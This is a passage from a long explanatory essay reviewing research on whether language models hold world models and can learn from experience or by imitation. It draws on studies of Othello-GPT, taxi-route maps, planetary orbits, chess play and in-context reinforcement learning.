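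A strong prior can also make a learner miss things. Dubey and colleagues made another small game with a princess and some hidden rewards. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Children, teapots and language models

Young children have had less time to form such assumptions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long compared them to scientists who learn by experimenting, which she thinks language models don't do. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes the models as a "cultural technology", like writing or libraries, that helps people pass on existing knowledge. The paper calls this imitation. Innovation means discovering something new through contact with the world, and culture depends on both.

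In one of their tests, participants had to choose an object to do a job without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler goes with a compass, but only the teapot has a round bottom to trace. Children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%, compared with 76% for GPT-4 and 59% for GPT-3.5. An older OpenAI model scored 9%, well below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because it kept choosing things like the ruler. When asked only which object went best with the usual tool, GPT-4 scored 83%, about the same as adults.

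The gap on this kind of question had closed by early 2025. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems with four options each, two of which were tempting but wrong. When the prompt told GPT-4o to consider each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than one percentage point below a group of 100 British adults. Without that instruction, it scored 12 to 14 points below them. Gjerde and colleagues also pointed out that the children in the earlier study had been closer to GPT-4 than to the adults, yet nobody had concluded that children can't innovate.

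Newer models still have trouble with the details. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including some from the GPT-5 family, on problems such as opening a sealed box with a key. The models often picked a plausible object, but their scores fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part of it and the property that makes it work. The models that were best at logical reasoning weren't the best at these problems. A language model helped produce the list of accepted answers, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been workable.

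None of these tests lets participants experiment. Someone who picks the teapot is applying old knowledge to a new problem, which a very good reader might also manage. Gopnik's other experiment, which used a virtual blicket detector (a toy box that lights up for certain objects), is more relevant. Four-year-olds played with it freely and worked out which blocks set it off. Yiu and colleagues then described the children's results in words to several language models from 2022 and 2023, and the models couldn't work out the rule. An important difference is that only the children chose their own tests. The test was also less new to the models than it seemed, since some of them cited the team's earlier papers in their answers.

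Children are better than adults at learning one kind of rule. The detector may respond to any one of several blocks (an "or" rule) or only to a combination (an "and" rule). Adults tend to assume "or", while preschoolers readily accept "and" when the evidence supports it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* reports that language-model agents tested in 2025 had the same bias as adults. But *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* found that adults do well on "and" rules when they can run their own tests, and that they need relatively few. The adults in earlier studies may have seemed biased toward "or" partly because they had to watch someone else's experiments.

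Four-year-olds already have a lot of prior training. At 12 waking hours a day, a child has had about 17,500 hours of experience by its fourth birthday, much of it spent stacking objects.

### Do infants imitate?

Some of that experience comes from watching other people, but Sutton gives this almost no importance. In the interview with Patel, he denied that children begin by imitating and said that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown how. Even when a baby tries to copy a sound, it hears only the result and has to work out how to move its mouth.

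That last point is a good one, because behaviour cloning needs a record of the demonstrator's actions, and a baby who copies its mother has no record of her muscle movements. The baby's imitation therefore has to include some trial and error. A language model does have such a record, because the writer's actions are the words on the page.

But Sutton's general claim goes too far. Yiu and colleagues cite experiments in which infants reproduce an action after seeing its effect, and in which children copy what a person meant to do and leave out the mistakes. Children and adults also "overimitate", copying steps that do nothing. Overimitating is a poor way to find out how an object works, but it makes sense if the demonstrator knows things that the learner can't easily discover.

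The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human success depends on copying earlier generations. Patel put one of Henrich's examples to Sutton. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no one could work them all out alone. Each generation copies its elders and perhaps improves a detail. Sutton agreed, but considered such copying "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

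How much copying others matters depends on which abilities one wants to explain. A squirrel can get by without it, but a person can't learn to hunt seals or write software that way, and those are the kinds of abilities that people usually compare with a language model's. If Henrich is right, copying has contributed a lot to human competence, although somebody still had to discover each step before others could copy it.

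### Is evolution a kind of pretraining?

If animals inherit a head start from evolution, a language model's pretraining might correspond to that inheritance rather than to anything an animal learns. Zador suggested in 2019 that supervised learning might as well be called "supervised evolution", since training has to give a network both what an animal inherits and what it learns in its lifetime. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar reply to Sutton in the essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). His example is a newborn zebra, which can run soon after birth and could never learn to do so in time by twitching its muscles at random. Karpathy considers pretraining a crude substitute for evolution, and compares the models to ghosts because they come from documents people left behind.

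Ilya Sutskever accepted part of this argument in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He said that evolution may well explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution could not have prepared anyone for those. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

The size of the genome supports Sutskever here. It holds less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have passed on much specific knowledge, and most of what people inherit is probably a way of learning. But the mice needed thousands of trials to learn the steering wheel task, which was also new to evolution, while a person would need one sentence of instruction. It may be mainly people who learn such unnatural tasks quickly, and they have language, teachers and years of practice at learning. A student who picks up programming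 in a few months has already spent a decade at school, which is a kind of pretraining on human knowledge. We can't ethically test how quickly children would learn without any of these advantages.

Pretraining and evolution also learn from different feedback. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. Animals die when they guess wrong about the world, whereas a language model's penalty depends only on what somebody wrote. Sutton could therefore accept that animals inherit a useful prior and still deny that text can provide one.

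In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues that even a mouse's brain is built from the start to model the physical world and to update the model quickly, and that in people language comes later and makes this machinery far more powerful. He objects that developers of language models reverse this order, beginning with patterns in text and hoping that the machinery will emerge. Finding out whether it does requires studying the models, because the analogy with evolution can't answer the question. In 2023, *Symbols and grounding in large language models* noted that there was not yet any experimental work on the analogy.

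The thirsty mice and people playing an unfamiliar game learn without prior training in the sense that they have had no practice in the environment and no instructions for it. But even a newborn chick starts with a prior from its inherited brain, and an adult also has decades of experience. A fair test would therefore let a language model keep its pretraining, put it in an environment that is equally new to every learner, and count how many actions each one needs.

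## Do language models contain a model of the world, or only of what people say?

Sutton thinks a pretrained language model models only what people would say, and Levine thinks it holds a copy of ideas people had already formed. To test such claims, researchers often pick a small world whose rules they know exactly, train a network on sequences from it, and look for a representation of that world inside the network. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small networks trained on a single task, and the experiments on large language models are fewer and less precise.

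### Othello-GPT

In the best-known case, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The transcripts list only the squares the players chose, with no mention of disc colours, colour changes or the board. The training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no skilled player to imitate.

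After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. When the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%. But the network might have learned a long list of shortcuts instead of a board, so they looked inside it:

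1. They ran the network on unfinished games and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. Each layer has 512 of them for the latest move.
2. They trained a probe, a much smaller network, to tell from those numbers whether a given square was empty, black or white.
3. They tested the probe on examples it hadn't trained on, and compared it with a probe for an untrained copy of the network.

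The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for probes of the untrained copy. This shows that the activations contain information about the board, but a probe can find information the network never uses. So the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, and then let the network finish its calculation. If the network used the board information, it should then have predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

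The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, while the old ones would have averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, which makes the result hard to explain unless the network contains something like a board.

These probes had to be fairly complex, because one that used only a weighted sum of the activations misclassified at least 20% of squares. The follow-up *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a weighted sum was enough if the probe was trained to identify the discs of the player about to move instead of the black discs. So a failed probe doesn't prove that a network has no world model, because the network may represent the world in different terms from the ones the researchers tested.

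*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on Othello games, all seven represented the board, with up to 99% accuracy. Probes have also found the coordinates of real places inside language models trained on ordinary text, as *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes. This is weaker evidence, because knowing where cities are isn't enough to predict what any action will do, and people have already written down those locations.

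Othello transcripts are also much cleaner than human writing. Every token is a move with an exact result, and no moves are false or missing.

### A street map that fails at the first detour

Predicting legal moves is an easier test than it sounds. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

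They proposed two stricter tests, which the three-button box illustrates. Pressing left twice turns the lamp on and off again, leaving the box in the same state as pressing the middle button once. A model of the box should therefore allow exactly the same continuations after either history. Pressing left once leaves the lamp lit, which is a different state, so the model should now allow "right, coin drops" to follow.

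Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a more realistic case, taxi trips in Manhattan converted into directions. Each sequence gave a start and a destination, then a compass direction for every step. One network trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. All three did very well on the usual measures. Nearly all their predicted turns were possible, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

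The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, their software replaced the network's choice with a random turn available at that intersection. The destination always remained reachable. A network with a perfect map would score 100% throughout the table.

| Training routes | Same-state test | Different-state test | Valid trips, no detours | Detours at 1% of steps | At 10% | At 75% |
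|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. With detours at 1% of steps, about a third of trips that long would include at least one. About a third of the first network's trips failed, so it seems that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail.

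Even the third network had not learned an accurate map. When the researchers drew the streets that its directions implied, some ran in impossible directions and others needed flyovers. The researchers also added random mistakes to correct directions, at the same rate as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just random slips.

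A likely reason the random-walk network did better is that random walks go down streets that a driver in a hurry would never take. It also had more training data than the others, but that probably isn't the main reason, because the traffic network had 14 times as much data and 17 times as many weights as the shortest-route network and did no better. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly on both and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. However, the championship network had also seen far fewer games.

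This partly supports Sutton, since a record of expert choices contains much more about the experts than about the places they avoid. But all of these networks learned by next-token prediction, so the difference came from the data, not the training objective.

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating, but it scored only 21% on the same-state test because it often accepted different further clues after two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible. The best score on that test was 53%, for a version of Qwen 1.5. All eight models are now well out of date.

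### Kepler's orbits and Newton's force

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that have nothing to do with ellipses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that can predict orbits has made the same step.

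Their method measures a network's inductive bias, which is how it tends to generalize from a small amount of data. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, even for systems it hadn't trained on. They then finetuned it on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system. If the network already represented something like Newton's mechanics, those few examples should have been enough for it to predict the remaining forces, but it predicted them poorly.

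They also finetuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems the formula was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which is nonsense, and each of the other four samples gave a different formula. The same search found Newton's law when it worked from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

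The study found a milder version of this problem in Othello. Networks finetuned to draw the whole board often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board tended to allow exactly the same next moves as the right one. Pretraining rewards only predicting moves, so it does little to make a network keep more of the board than that requires. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a world model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose. By that standard, these networks had a world model with a narrow purpose, but it was still useful for other tasks. A transformer pretrained on moves learned to judge which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

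*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure with orbits to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other, and it never fully did. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added some noise during training to stop small errors from growing, their network predicted orbits well. Its activations contained the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly, which matches Kepler's description of orbits. Newton's force appeared clearly only when they limited the network's input to the last two positions.

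There is a simple reason for that. Over a short time step Δt, the next position of a planet with mass m is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \frac{\vec F}{m}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a network that sees only two positions has little left to learn except the force. The researchers had therefore built much of Newton's theory into the setup. They also made the problem easier by giving every planet the same sun, while the suns in the earlier study varied in mass. In their tests, the Kepler network predicted long orbits better than the Newton one, so training for accurate prediction didn't favor Newton's law. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force law would hold up in situations unlike the training data, but they didn't test this.

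Newton's law appears many times in the training text of large language models, but a small test suggests that they can still fail to recognise a case of it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments, with the strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the missing force values. The prompt said that a planet was orbiting the sun but not that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, though the test covered only five solar systems and used models from mid-2025. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use cases from the philosophy of science to question whether even a good world model would amount to human-level understanding.

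### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach many different goals must have learned a model of its environment. They reason from what an agent can do, whereas the studies above all examine what a network contains.

Suppose the box is worn, and the right button releases a coin only some of the time when the lamp is lit. An agent gets 100 tries and must commit with its first press to one of two goals, getting at most 60 coins or getting more than 60. A competent agent will choose the goal that is more likely to succeed. An observer can repeat this with other numbers in place of 60 to find where the agent's choice switches. If it switches at about 70, the button must work about 70% of the time. The observer has then recovered part of the agent's world model from its choices alone.

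In the theorem, a goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success on each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate P̂ recovered from the agent's choices satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth. The bound gets tighter as the agent becomes more reliable (smaller δ) or handles longer goals (larger n). If n is 1, the bound guarantees nothing, and the paper shows that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action may need no world model. The taxi networks don't contradict the theorem, since each trip had a single destination.

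The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and observes the state completely. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the requirement that agents succeed reliably may be stricter than necessary.

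The theorem doesn't show that any particular language model is such an agent, or that an agent uses its world model to plan. It shows only that the agent's choices contain the information. It covers new goals in a familiar environment, so an agent could meet all its conditions in one building and still get lost in another. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, because the agent must also know what causes what.

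### The argument from chess

Critics of language models often point to chess, because the rules are simple and the training text must contain them many times. In *LLMs aren't world models*, Yossi Kreinin, a programmer who blogs as yosefk (2025), described beating language models by playing weak moves on purpose, since recorded games contain far fewer weak openings than strong ones. One model played sensibly until about move 10, when it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. In a new attempt in August 2025, a model lost track of the board by move 9. Kreinin argued that knowing where the pieces are would barely help a model predict text about chess, so training wouldn't teach it to track them.

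In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes how ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to play an illegal move within four to six moves. Marcus defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation, and compares it to the explicit data structures that ordinary chess programs use. He says the only solid evidence he has seen that language models can form such a model comes from Othello.

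Othello-GPT weakens Kreinin's argument, because it learned the board just by being trained to predict moves. But it trained only on Othello, while chess is a tiny part of what a language model trains on, so training puts much less pressure on a language model to track the pieces. The critics' examples are good evidence that the models they tried had no reliable model of the board, but weaker evidence that language models can't learn one.

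*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which language models played chess against an opponent that moved at random. Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, and reasoning models won 45%. One version of o3 won all 30 of its games. Against a chess program, a version of o3 that reasoned less played slightly better than an average member of a popular chess website. Unlike Kreinin's opponents, these models didn't need to track the pieces, because they could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Many of the weaker models' losses came from failing to answer in the required form.

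In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested whether models can apply the rules of chess to unfamiliar positions. They gave each model a written description of a position and asked for the best move. Some positions were common in expert games, some were reached by playing 20 random legal moves, and some had pieces scattered at random. When they tested two recent models at their lowest reasoning settings in March 2026, the rate of illegal moves rose sharply as the positions became less familiar.

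| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in expert games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random legal moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces scattered at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in every position, so a player who had fully learned them shouldn't break them so much more often in an unfamiliar one. Scattering the pieces probably makes legal moves harder to find, because the king starts in check more often, and some of Claude's errors were answers in an unusable format. These problems could explain part of the increase from 0.2% to more than half, but probably not all of it.

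When Pleiss and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at moderate length, it made far fewer illegal moves, and its play improved most in absolute terms on the scattered boards. It still lost the equivalent of a knight or bishop per move there on average, after writing about 17,000 tokens for each position. A model that reasons can work out the position in its own text, much as models playing unfamiliar games write themselves notes in symbols, so a test at the lowest reasoning setting shows only part of what it can do. Pleiss and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps models use what they already know, since each extra token brought a smaller relative improvement on the stranger boards.

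Language models already make useful world models for websites, which people have written about much more than scattered chess pieces. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, a system in which a language model predicts in words what each possible click would do before the system chooses one. WebDreamer did substantially better than systems that act without looking ahead. Its predictions get much less accurate as it looks further ahead, because each prediction starts from the page predicted before it.

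## Can a system learn how to learn by imitation?

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that imitating a learner can't give a system the ability to keep learning. But since 2022, researchers have used imitation alone to train several networks that explore, run experiments and improve with practice. These results don't necessarily contradict Byrnes, because the networks learned for short periods in small worlds, while he is mainly concerned with learning that continues for years.

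### Copying a learner whose weights change

Byrnes's example is a deep Q-network, a kind of program that learned to play Atari games in 2013. It corrects its estimates much as the reinforcement learner did at the three-button box, but it stores them in the weights of a neural network, because a video game has too many states for a table. The argument goes like this:

1. A deep Q-network starts with random weights and gets better at the game Breakout over a million rounds of training.
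2. A transformer watches the whole process and learns to predict the Q-network's next move.
3. The developers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by making the moves it predicts.
4. From then on, only the transformer's activations can change. To keep improving as the Q-network would have, they must reproduce the effect of millions of further changes to the Q-network's weights.
5. In practice, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps and change the weights each time. A system that does this is running a learning algorithm, not imitating one.

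Byrnes accepts that in principle, an ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the Q-network's learning rule and run it, but no real computer could do this. He also accepts that a network can imitate a few weight updates in its activations. He says a language model might imitate someone who has studied category theory for a month. But it couldn't imitate how that person changed during the month, at least not in a way that would extend to years of work in a field missing from its training data. He also thinks no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into an expert. His argument doesn't cover systems whose weights keep changing after release.

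Some learning doesn't have to happen one step at a time, however. Suppose a learner keeps track of the average reward *m* from a button, and corrects it after the *n*th press brings a reward *r*:

$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{r - m}{n}$$

After 1,000 presses the learner has made 1,000 corrections, but anyone with a list of the rewards can get the same result by adding them up and dividing by 1,000. A deep Q-network has no known shortcut like this, because each update depends on the previous weights and on the moves they led to. An experiment with a few buttons can therefore show that a system can pick up some kinds of learning by imitation, but it doesn't test the kind Byrnes has in mind.

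### When the demonstrator knows more than the imitator

Imitation can fail even when there are only two choices. Suppose a slot machine has two arms, one that pays with probability 0.8 and one that pays with 0.2. An expert knows which arm is better and always pulls it. An imitator has watched the expert play many such machines, where A and B were the better arm equally often. On a new machine, the imitator can't tell which arm is better, so it picks at random. It pulls A, and A doesn't pay.

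If the imitator treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, it reasons that the expert would certainly have pulled A if A were good and never otherwise:

$$P(\text{A is good}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 \times 0.8} = 1$$

It is now certain that A is good, and no number of failures will change its mind. If it treats the pull as its own intervention, the pull itself tells it nothing and only the result counts:

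$$P(\text{A is good}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2$$

A second failure would lower this to about 0.06.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind of reasoning a self-delusion. The paper demonstrates it on a machine with five arms, where the best arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert was less reliable here, choosing the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one of three runs, the imitator that reasoned this way pulled the same bad arm 19 times out of 20 and got only five rewards.

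The imitator got stuck because it mistook its own pulls for the expert's. If an arm is the best, the expert is six times as likely to pull it, and it is only a third as likely to fail. So each time the imitator pulled an arm and it failed, the imitator became twice as confident in that arm relative to each of the others. The imitators that treated their pulls as interventions tried several arms and chose the best one in 14 of their last 15 pulls.

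Language models face a version of this problem because people often write about things a model can't observe. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. The effect is small when the rest of the context makes the truth clear. To prevent this mistake, they suggest letting the learner act for itself during training while an expert says what they would have done at each point. They leave open how to prevent it when no expert is available and the learner has only recorded demonstrations, and they point out that more recordings wouldn't solve the problem.

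The delusion disappears if the demonstrator knows no more than the imitator. The 1 and the 0 in the first formula are the expert's probabilities of pulling arm A when it is good and when it is bad. A demonstrator who doesn't know which arm is good is equally likely to pull A in both cases, so the two probabilities cancel and leave the second formula. This is a good reason to imitate learners as well as experts.

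### Copying a learner's whole history

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran reinforcement-learning programs on many separate tasks and saved everything the programs did, from their first unskilled actions to their last skilled ones. They trained a transformer to predict each action from a stretch of this history that covered several attempts. Because the programs kept improving, the transformer had to predict the next improvement as well as the current level of skill. They then froze its weights and gave it new tasks.

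In the simplest environment, Dark Room, the player moves around a grid of 81 squares and gets a reward only at a goal square that it can't see. Another version hides a key and a door, which makes 6,561 possible tasks (81 × 81), and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer improved from one attempt to the next in all the environments, and it became nearly perfect at finding keys and doors. It learned from less experience than the programs it had imitated, although those programs ended up slightly better. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore. Learning was nearly perfect only when the context was long enough to hold two to four attempts.

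Dark Room doesn't require much of a learning algorithm, though. Critics soon noticed that its tasks differ only in which square holds the goal, so a player can do very well by wandering until it finds the reward and then going straight back there every time. Another experiment, on a machine with ten arms, is harder to dismiss. The rewards came mostly from odd-numbered arms in training and mostly from even-numbered ones in the test. The transformer did almost as well as the hand-written algorithm it had copied, so it can't simply have memorised which arms tend to give rewards. But an imitator can keep track of ten arms with simple sums, without repeating a long series of updates.

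Byrnes thinks this line of research confuses learning a task from a teacher with learning how to learn. He compares it to watching a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss, then beating the same boss in five minutes, which shows you learned about the boss. To separate the two, he suggests ending the training data well before the teacher stops improving, then checking whether the imitator goes on to discover things the teacher hadn't found by that point.

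This seems a fair test, and Byrnes found no convincing example in the papers readers sent him. One was *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025). He objected that none of the learning curves in its first figure showed the student doing better than the teacher it had seen. A reader did report a small success with a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from step to step. It had trained on runs of 50 slot machine pulls, but it kept learning up to the 100th pull.

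A transformer trained to imitate a teacher also tends to copy the teacher's inefficient behavior. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) addresses this by having the transformer learn a world model of the new task in its context, as well as copy the teacher's choices. The teacher's inefficiency doesn't affect how the environment responds to each action, so the transformer can plan with a world model that doesn't inherit it.

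*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes a model of this kind as first inferring which task it faces and then acting as the original algorithm would on that task. This is useful, but it isn't learning in Byrnes's sense, because the model must have trained on similar tasks.

### Copying an expert's response to failure

An expert's knowledge causes delusions only when the imitator confuses its own actions with the expert's. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by keeping the expert's knowledge out of the recorded actions. They knew the best arm of a five-armed slot machine and trained a transformer to predict it from a record of more or less random pulls and their rewards. The choice of arms in the record revealed nothing about which was best, so the transformer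 had to rely on the rewards.

The transformer explored about as well as algorithms designed for exploration, though nobody had shown it how. When its record was empty or ambiguous, it gave several arms a substantial probability, and the software drew one at random. As results came in, it favored fewer arms. This amounts to posterior sampling, a well-studied strategy that pulls each arm with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. With the two-armed machine, this strategy would pull A 20% of the time after one failure. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) calls such a transformer's behavior before its first result its prior.

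Lee and colleagues also found that an imitator can do better than the algorithm that produced its data. On some machines, the arms' rewards followed a hidden pattern. The transformer learned to use this pattern even when the records came from an algorithm that ignored it, although the researchers had supplied the right answers during training.

The training records also have to cover the situations the transformer will encounter later, which quickly becomes impractical. If each of five arms either gives a reward or doesn't, one pull has 10 possible outcomes and 20 pulls have 10<sup>20</sup> possible histories.

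In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the student produces the histories itself. Suppose a reward lies behind one of three doors. At first the student picks a door at random every time. The researchers then show it examples in which it has just failed at the first door and an expert goes to the right one. The expert sometimes goes to the second door and sometimes to the third, but never to the first, so the student learns to try a different door after a failure. In the next round the examples include two failures and the expert always goes to the remaining door, so the student learns to search even though the expert never does.

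The method worked in 11 environments, including simulated robots and mazes. In some robot tasks, it needed about a hundredth as much practice as reinforcement learning. A real robot arm with its cameras switched off learned to try one place after another until it grasped a cube. Poddar and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that the student's shortfall from posterior sampling grows in proportion to the number of attempts, whereas it can grow with the square of that number for a student trained on fixed records.

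They compared their method with Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote short programs to make a simulated robot put a peg in a hole. With only a camera on the robot's wrist, Claude succeeded about 50% of the time and their student about 78%. They conclude that frontier models still cannot explore from context. But the gap was nearly as large with full information, when Claude succeeded about 65% of the time and the expert about 90%. Most of Claude's disadvantage therefore probably came from handling the peg, not from searching for it.

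A more fundamental limit of the method is that the student can only try things that an expert would do in some situation. An expert who knows where the keys are has no reason to turn on the light, so a student would never learn to turn it on to look for them. Training also requires an expert who already knows the answer to every task, so the student can't practice on problems that nobody has solved.

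Progress towards new kinds of environment has been slower. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) called it an open challenge to extend this kind of learning beyond toy tasks and single domains. Its successor, *Vintix II* (2026), used Lee and colleagues' method with a much larger dataset from several domains. It still couldn't transfer to entirely new domains, because nobody has yet made a model of this kind that can handle any number of inputs and outputs.

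### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

A student who reads about other people's experiments can learn how to run new ones. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network can do the same. They built a world of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others, with links that changed in every episode. An expert first changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The network learned only by imitating recordings of the expert.

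In all these recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test, D was the main influence on E. The network discovered this through its own experiments and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had raised the target most. In a second test, the world had ten variables and a cue showed which five mattered. The network experimented on exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen in training.

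The network had copied a method and used it to find a fact that contradicted everything in its training data. Sutton treats imitation and learning from experience as alternatives, so his argument doesn't easily account for this. The delusion problem doesn't arise in the experimental phase, because the expert starts without knowing the links and changes every relevant variable whatever the links are. But the network didn't have to invent the method, and the worlds were small, with a fixed set of variables and no feedback loops.

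Lampinen and colleagues then tried a similar task with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The model had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which one of the three features was never the right answer. Chinchilla could still identify that feature as the right answer through its own experiments, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging contain a lot of both, so pretraining text may teach more about experimenting than a plain record of actions would.

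### Do language models respond to rewards in their context?

Language models that improve over repeated attempts may not be using the rewards they receive. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave a model a record of its previous attempts at programming problems and science tasks, with the score for each. The model did better with this record than without it, but it improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, replaced them with random numbers or removed them.

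In a stricter test, six small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini, each saw five fixed attempts at a set of programming problems, with either true or false scores. Seeing the attempts didn't help in 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. In another 133 it helped, but true scores worked no better than false ones. True scores gave the best result in only 14.

The study also measured how often one of the models, Qwen-3.5-9B, wrote out the worst or best attempt in its record again:

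| What the model saw | Repeats the worst attempt | Repeats the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |

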